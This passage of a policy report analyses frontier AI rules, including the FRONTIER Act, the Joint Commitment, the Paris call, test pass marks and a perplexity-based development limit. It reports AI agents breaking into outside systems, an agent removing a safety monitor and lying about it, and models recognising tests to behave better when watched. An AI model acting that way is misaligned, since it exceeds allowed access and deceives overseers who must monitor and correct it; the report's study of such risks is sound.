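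- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the previous three years.
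- A very large developer must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation. For this group the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The June draft used one threshold, annual revenue of more than $500 million (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Counting spending brings in well-funded laboratories that sell very little. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defends the size limits by arguing that start-ups should not have to deal with rules meant for a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which could defeat their purpose. If better methods make it possible to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power,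 Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

#### Who writes the detail

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Each developer would then write its own framework, describing how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". To get a licence, the verification organisation would have to submit its own benchmarks and methods to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would have to find them adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry.

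That last condition would probably keep SAFA from qualifying as a verifier if three developers fund and govern it, because it could hardly demonstrate independence from the industry. It could still write the industry practices that frameworks have to take into account. The bill also requires the annual auditors to follow "generally accepted" auditing practices. Few of those exist yet for frontier AI, so an industry body that wrote good ones early could have a lot of influence without any legal power.

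The idea of licensed verifiers comes from Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted it in several states. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a Fathom staff member, argues that governments now rely almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Fathom takes money from philanthropists and none from corporations, but it has a stake in the success of its own idea.

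#### How verification would work

Suppose a verifier concludes that a very large developer's protection against biological misuse is too weak. It sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has seven days after that to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, including the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The verifier reports again within six months, or sooner if it learns something that overturns its earlier conclusion.

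The verifier judges whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, because the bill does not explain how to weigh benefits against risk. For example, a verifier who expects a model to help cure cancer could accept a substantial risk of disaster.

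The bill is also not very clear about what happens after a bad report. A company that shuts the verifier out, misses a deadline or misleads the Under Secretary faces a penalty of up to $1 million per day, but the bill sets no comparable penalty for inadequate safeguards. It leaves the Under Secretary to define by regulation when corrective action becomes mandatory. Much of the scheme's strength would therefore depend on a regulation that has not been written.

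The bill is much firmer in an emergency. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order. A final order lasts 90 days and the Secretary can renew it. The Secretary does not need a judge's approval first, unlike under the Anthropic draft described earlier. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million per day, and wilful ones can bring up to ten years in prison.

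In return, developers would get some protection from improvised orders. The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of the June export controls, although an administration could still restrict a model by citing a different reason.

The verifiers would also be largely immune from lawsuits if a model they assessed caused a catastrophe. They would be liable only if a victim proved, with clear and convincing evidence, that their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The bill gives developers no similar immunity, so an approving report would not protect them as the early version of SB 813 would have.

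OpenAI supports parts of the bill. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement in September, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

#### What would happen to state law

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would affect laws already in force. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had already warned that the June draft could pre-empt all three.

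For the largest developers, the federal rules would often be stricter than the state rules they replaced. The bill would require developers to report incidents within three days and undergo an annual audit, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days and requires no annual audit. But the ban on state rules would apply to anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including companies the federal duties don't cover. For example, a state could not require a developer to disclose the catastrophic risks of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the bill would not require it either. Pre-emption in the June draft would have expired after three years. The bill's version covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date.

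The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Opponents fear it would sideline state legislatures, the only ones that have acted. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called states "a backstop for tech accountability" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposes any pre-emption of state authority over AI.

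### Mandatory review and the new Congress

The American AI Security Act would leave much less to private bodies. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing or substantially modifying them. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a 30-day review that could be extended once by another 30 days.

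A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. That protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed reviewer would let models through unexamined. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about clearances, but the NSA could also lack capacity if several companies submitted models in the same month.

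The elections of November 2026 changed the prospects for all these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. States could then set stricter rules than the federal standard, so the bill could lose the support of Republicans and companies that backed it because they wanted uniform rules.

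Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would still need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

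States may well act before Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and many of the winning candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance. A state legislature now considering its own frontier AI law cannot know whether Congress will replace it, add to it or do nothing.

### Australia's plan

Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would make safety and security rules mandatory for every frontier AI company operating there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce the duties, with technical help from the Australian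 AI Safety Institute.

The government calls these rules the Australian AI Standards, but they would be law rather than consensus documents. On the same day, it released a review of how OpenAI's agents got into a government health website, and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The incident seems to have made the government less willing to wait for companies to agree among themselves.

As of the announcement, the government had not produced a draft bill, set a starting date, defined a frontier company, given a figure for the "significant penalties" or explained what independent evaluation would involve. If it wants to avoid writing its own tests, it could recognise the EU code or an industry standard as one way of meeting the duties. A consortium that wanted this would benefit from taking part in the consultation.

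The table compares the main measures as of early December 2026. Only the first four were in place by then, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Who writes the detail | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Experts chairing the code of practice, then each company in its framework | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
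| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, partly in secret | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | None for staying out |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer, in its own framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly each developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
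| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department, each developer and licensed verifiers | Auditors, verifiers and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Commerce Department, with defence and intelligence agencies | NSA | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| Australian AI Standards (plan) | Government, after consultation | A new regulator | "Significant", amount not set |

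### Do industry standards prepare law or displace it?

Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies can work out by trial what a legislature would otherwise have to guess. Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own. California made publishing one compulsory in 2025. According to DLA Piper's lawyers, as cited by Hendrix, the federal draft of June 2026 appeared to draw on the state laws. Legislators had existing documents to work from, and companies could hardly call a duty impossible when they said they were already fulfilling it.

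However, the laws adopted the weakness of industry practice along with its strengths. Each company chose its own thresholds under the voluntary frameworks, and it still does under SB 53. The most serious attempt to correct this, the licensed verifier who judges whether a framework is good enough, came from a philanthropically funded outsider. Industry practice seems to have been a much better basis for laws about procedure than for laws about how much risk is acceptable, probably because a company has little reason to volunteer a limit that might stop its own product.

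The opposite claim, that industry standards displace law, is harder to test because nobody can know what laws legislators would have passed without those standards. The White House's reported instruction to the three developers behind SAFA partly fits the claim. But the plan for SAFA did not stop Gottheimer from introducing mandatory review or Australia from announcing a regulator. OpenAI endorsed a federal audit requirement on the same day it confirmed its work on the industry body. If the companies hoped a private body would make legislation unnecessary, that had not happened by December.

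Pre-emption is the more concrete danger. A federal statute built around developers' own frameworks can override state law, which a voluntary standard cannot do. Two large technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, while Public Citizen and other consumer advocates objected to its pre-emption clause. Companies reasonably complain about having to report the same incident in several formats on several deadlines, but SB 53 already contains a milder remedy than pre-emption. It lets California designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, so that a developer can satisfy both with one report, while leaving the state free to demand more on other subjects.

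The European code shows how a legislature can use industry's knowledge without waiting indefinitely for it. The AI Act set the drafters a deadline and required the Commission to judge whether the code was adequate. If it was not, or if the drafters had not finished by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. The developers therefore knew that they would still face rules if they withdrew. Hassabis's proposal has no such fallback while testing is voluntary. Congress would have to add one, which would require only setting a date and naming an agency.

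## Turning company promises into requirements that can be checked

An agency or industry body needs definite requirements to check, whether or not a statute backs it. The public promises AI companies have made about frontier models since 2023 are the obvious starting point. One of SAFA's reported functions would be to specify how developers should carry out those promises. This is harder than it sounds, because an auditor cannot test for a quality as vague as being "robust".

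### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could argue that they didn't cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The document gave no way to settle such a dispute.

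The British and South Korean governments announced the next set of commitments on 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises them as three outcomes: companies should manage the risks of their models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it. The most demanding commitment was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

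Under the Seoul text, each company was also to publish its safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had published a document by then, but it was much harder to judge whether the thresholds in it were any good, since each company chose its own.

### The Joint Commitment

President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that Trump posted the document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", although its own title is the Joint Commitment. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

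Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. The company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment means, roughly, whether they behave as their developer intends). The controls apply during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
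2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan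 Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the document as a path to self-regulation but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The structure closely resembles how American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is a sensible structure to borrow, but accountants also have detailed rules on what counts as a working control, and the Joint Commitment has none. It does not set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of its four points defines a frontier model.

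A meeting on 3 December between members of the White House's AI task force and the six companies produced some deadlines. SpaceX represented xAI, which it owns. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which described the results as official deadlines for the four central goals of a "nonbinding accord". The table is based on CNA's report of the White House statement.

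| Point | What the companies agreed in December | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting controls in place | 31 December 2026 | What the controls must detect or prevent |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Whether all six share one set of standards |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | Its size, its powers and who can overrule it |
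| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | What the auditor may see and what it checks against |
| Board committee | "Aim" to have it meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 | What it must do about a bad report |

The dates are an improvement because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But their order is odd. The deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the company and the auditor may have to agree on the scope of the audit before either knows what the company must do to pass. The company could use that month to negotiate an easy first audit. It could also get useful advice on the standards, but an auditor who helps write them is poorly placed to criticise them later.

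The wording also changed. In September the companies promised that models would not get into systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement refers to "unexpected" ways. These are different tests, because if a company already knows that its agents sometimes probe outside networks, the next case is unintended but hardly unexpected. The change may just be loose writing in a press release, but an auditor would still have to choose which word to apply.

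### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security came out of a meeting of about fifty participants that French President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November 2026. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but their governments did not sign. China did not sign either, BetaKit reports.

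ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the French presidency's communiqué. Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating risks, focused on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. They will publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in one public repository. They also promise to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents.

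Developers agree to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, create ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable when a large accident crosses borders.

The public repository is probably the most useful idea in the call, and the Joint Commitment has no equivalent. But results in a standard format are comparable only if the developers ran the same test, and the signatories still have to agree on one. Somebody also has to decide which results are too sensitive to publish. If each developer decides for itself, it may withhold embarrassing results by classifying them as sensitive.

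Developers also cannot fully keep the promise to interrupt models once they have published the weights, as Mistral and Cohere both have, because they cannot switch off copies that run on other people's computers. A checkable version would have to cover only the copies a developer serves itself, or set a different requirement for developers of open-weight models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the communiqué set no timetable or penalties.

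### Six decisions

To get from promises like these to a standard, the drafters have to decide six things:

- which developers and models the rule covers
- what harm it is supposed to prevent
- which test shows whether the harm is likely
- what result counts as a pass
- what the developer must do after a failure
- when the body will revise the rule

#### Whom the rule covers

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the American ones.

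Compute thresholds become less effective as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ after about 27 months. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then miss some models with the dangerous abilities it was meant to cover.

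A capability threshold is more closely tied to the harm, but it is circular, because the developer has to test the model to find out whether the rule requires testing. Hassabis's plan eases this problem by screening models on general benchmarks first, so the developer of a weak model has very little testing to do.

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies, but revenue has almost nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. It seems best to use compute or an inexpensive screen to determine which models need testing, the test results to determine which safeguards a model needs, and revenue to determine how much paperwork the developer has to file. The choice between "and" and "or" also affects who is covered. A rule for developers above 10²⁶ operations *and* $500 million in revenue excludes a rich laboratory that sells nothing, while the same rule with "or" includes any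 large company that trains a small model.

#### The harm

The Joint Commitment lists fields, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, that are too broad to test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is more exact about biology. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help that they could not otherwise get and that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. An evaluator can design an experiment around this definition because it specifies a kind of person, an act and a comparison with what that person could do without the model.

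The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 technical report on risk taxonomy and thresholds explains how developers choose the risks and thresholds in their frameworks. A drafter of requirements could take definitions from it, but like the Forum's briefs, it doesn't commit any member to a particular threshold.

#### The test and the pass mark

MLCommons went much further with its AILuminate safety benchmark, launched in December 2024. The benchmark covers twelve hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons wrote 12,000 practice prompts and kept another 12,000 hidden for official tests. Other AI models check whether each response breaks the benchmark's written rules.

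The grades run from "poor" to "excellent". For most grades, MLCommons compares the model with a reference system built from some of the safer small open-weight models of the time. A model is "good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many bad responses as the reference, and "poor" if it gives more than three times as many. "Excellent" has a fixed standard of fewer than 0.1% bad responses.

When MLCommons replaces the reference with a safer one, "good" becomes harder to earn even though the rule stays the same. This keeps pressure on developers, but "good" still means only that a model is about as safe as its contemporaries, which might all be unsafe. The fixed standard has a definite meaning, but someone has to justify the number chosen. MLCommons lets the benchmark's users decide what happens when a model fails.

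#### Who drafts, and how quickly

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works much more slowly, commonly taking about three years to produce a standard. The committee first seeks consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues. National standards bodies then vote on the draft, with one vote each. It passes the main ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO reviews each published standard at least every five years.

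Company experts in the national delegations still do much of the drafting. But a smaller rival or a consumer group can object through its national body, and the committee has to try to resolve the objection. The Forum's members, by contrast, can publish a brief as soon as a handful of companies agree.

ISO's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, requires a company to have policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews for its AI work. A certifier can approve all of these without testing whether any model will help someone hack into a hospital. ISO's three-year process suits management procedures, which change slowly, but it is too slow for frontier model tests. A new body could reasonably take its management rules from ISO and write its own tests.

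### From "robust internal controls" to a clause

The Joint Commitment is hard to check largely because its verbs are vague. A company can satisfy "monitor" by watching a problem happen without acting on it. "Empower" could mean giving someone a budget, a veto or just encouragement. "Ensure" looks stronger, but no developer can guarantee how a model will always behave, so readers will take it to mean "try hard". To make the commitments checkable, a drafter has to replace each verb with a specific act that either happened or did not.

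Take the part about models that hack into other systems. The drafter first has to replace "unintended", because nobody can audit an intention, and it is not clear whether the developer's or the user's intention matters. A written list of permitted systems avoids both problems. The clause might then read:

> This clause applies to any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or that passes the body's screening test for hacking ability. Before giving the model access to an outside network, and after any substantial change to its training or safeguards, the developer runs it on at least 3,000 different tasks in a sealed copy of a working network. Each task lists the systems the model may use and leaves at least one other system within its reach. An outside evaluator writes half of the tasks and keeps them secret until the test. The developer records every action in a log that the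 model cannot alter. The model passes if it never tries to log in to, change or exploit an unlisted system. If it fails, the developer keeps it off outside networks, reports the failure to the body within 72 hours, and may retest it once, on new tasks, after changing the model or its safeguards. Any further retest needs the body's permission. The body replaces the tasks and reviews the numbers in this clause every six months.

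An auditor with the logs, the lists and the date the model first reached an outside network could answer nearly every question here with a yes or a no. The word "substantial" is still vague, so the body would have to publish examples of changes that count. The clause also covers models that the developer uses only internally, because the duty depends on network access, not release. A rule that began at release would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face during a test.

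One reason to require a log that the model cannot alter is that a model may interfere with its own monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

The second point of the Joint Commitment also needs to be made checkable. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. An "empowered" team could be ignored too if it had no power to stop anything. A checkable version would let the head of the team halt a training run or a release, and only the board committee could overrule that decision. The committee would have to give its reasons in writing, so that an auditor could ask to see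 them.

### What a pass mark proves

The clause requires 3,000 tests. Running only 300 would cost less, but a model that passed all 300 could still be less safe than that result suggests.

Suppose a model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through 300 of them with no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is 0.99%. So a clean run of 300 tests gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. (A convenient shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests.)

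If the model then handles a million similar requests a day, a 1% failure rate means about 10,000 daily failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000. The table shows how models of different quality would do.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 300 tests with no failures | Failures per day at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
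| 0.5% | 22% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 20,000 |

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the model fails no more than once a day, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. For catastrophic harms, no practical amount of this testing will give enough assurance, so the developer also needs other safeguards, such as filters, monitoring after release and limits on who can use the model.

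Retests can make the pass mark useless. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 300-test version in one attempt. If its developer can make ten attempts, each with fresh tests, and report the best one, the chance rises to about 40%. The clause therefore limits attempts and requires a report of every failure.

A zero-failure rule also rejects some good models. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the 0.1% bound, would fail the 3,000-task test about a quarter of the time. The body could keep the same bound by requiring about 4,750 tasks and allowing one failure, and the same model would then pass about 92% of the time. Developers therefore have some reason to pay for longer tests.

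The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the results are independent. If an evaluator writes 30 attacks and rewords each one ten times, the 300 results may carry little more information than 30 would, in which case the bound rises to nearly 10%. A frontier developer can easily run 3,000 tasks, but it is hard to write 3,000 that differ substantively.

The second assumption is that the tests resemble real use. If every test is an attack but only one in a thousand real requests is, a 1% failure rate means ten failures a day across a million requests, instead of 10,000. But attackers do not pick their methods at random. Once one of them finds a method that works, the rest can copy it, and the average failure rate becomes a poor guide to how often attacks succeed.

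### Tests that models recognise

The second assumption can also fail because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and never fails those, but fails 2% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate across the whole test is then 0.2%, and it has about a 55% chance of passing all 300 tests. In real use it would fail 20,000 times per million requests. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more likely to see a failure, but the model would still look ten times safer than it is.

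Drafters can reduce the problem by requiring the developer to compare test results with the model's behavior after release. They can also require evaluators to build tests from records of real work, estimate how often the model identifies a task as a possible test, and publish that estimate beside the score. Evaluators often look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but that works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

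In a post on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that models would become more aware of being evaluated and that the main current ways of auditing alignment would degrade further. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the passage. Partly for this reason, Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that does not depend on watching how a model behaves.

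### Pachocki's limit on development

The post *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a document it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always predicted the next token correctly and with certainty would score zero, so lower is better.

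OpenAI published its own scores, which developers normally keep secret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of company code it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been trying on its models. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know what they will be.

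The differences look small. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37%. The model at 0.76 gave it about 47%, and a model in the predicted window would give it about 50%.

Pachocki then proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that monitor chains of thought. Further limits would work the same way. According to Mint's *Explained*, he considers this urgent because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and these might outpace safety work.

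A limit based on perplexity would stay useful longer than a compute threshold, because when a developer finds a way to train a better model with the same number of operations, the model's perplexity falls while its compute stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluator METR who makes this point and prefers perplexity to compute, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

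Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 6,000-byte document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. A model that splits the document into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,800 has a loss of 0.65 and appears to have crossed the limit. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models 0.195, so a standard could fix this fairly easily.

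Developers would find it harder to agree on the text used for the measurement. No rival can run its models on OpenAI's private code, and a public dataset would soon leak into everyone's training data. An outside body could hold a secret dataset and run the measurement, much as MLCommons does with its hidden prompts. But developers train on different mixtures of data, as Pachocki acknowledges. A developer that wanted to stay under a limit measured on code could train its model on less code, making the model look weaker than it is.

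Pachocki himself lists other weaknesses. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and close to it a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in ability. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. This last weakness seems the most serious for a development limit. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70, they could still make models more capable through reasoning and other later training, and would have a strong reason to shift their spending to those methods. The proposal's "other measurements" would have to detect these gains, but Pachocki has not specified what those measurements are.

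Other companies have been cautious. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while, but early reports named no other developer that had agreed to the proposal.

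Pachocki has started on two of the six decisions, the test and the revisions. He has also partly decided what happens at the limit, where a developer would have to wait. He did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that the proposal also leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. The milestone needs the most work. A developer waiting at the limit would lose money every week and would want to believe that its new monitoring tool was good enough, so the companies would have to agree on the test for that tool before any of them reached the limit.

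## Deciding whether and how to release model weights

A passing evaluation result applies to the model that the evaluator tested. If the developer runs that model only on its own computers, customers use the same model until the developer changes it. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can modify the model into one that the evaluator did not test. The developer has most of its control before release, so a standards body that covers open-weight models has to specify what evidence it requires before the weights are published.

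### What the developer gives up

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

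The developer also loses control of the safeguards. A hosted service usually has filters that block dangerous requests and answers, but people who run the model themselves can leave them out. They can also train the model further (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing. According to Casper and colleagues, people have made thousands of modified versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

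Finally, the developer can't see what people do with the model. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and said it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

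### What users and the public gain

Researchers can study an open-weight model's internal workings as well as its responses. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, needs access to weights for some of its safety research, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Open weights also help with privacy and local control. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to the developer, and nobody can change or discontinue the model while the hospital depends on it. Anthropic's customers had no such protection against the export controls of June 2026. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, argues that an AI system can truly belong to its user only if the weights are open.

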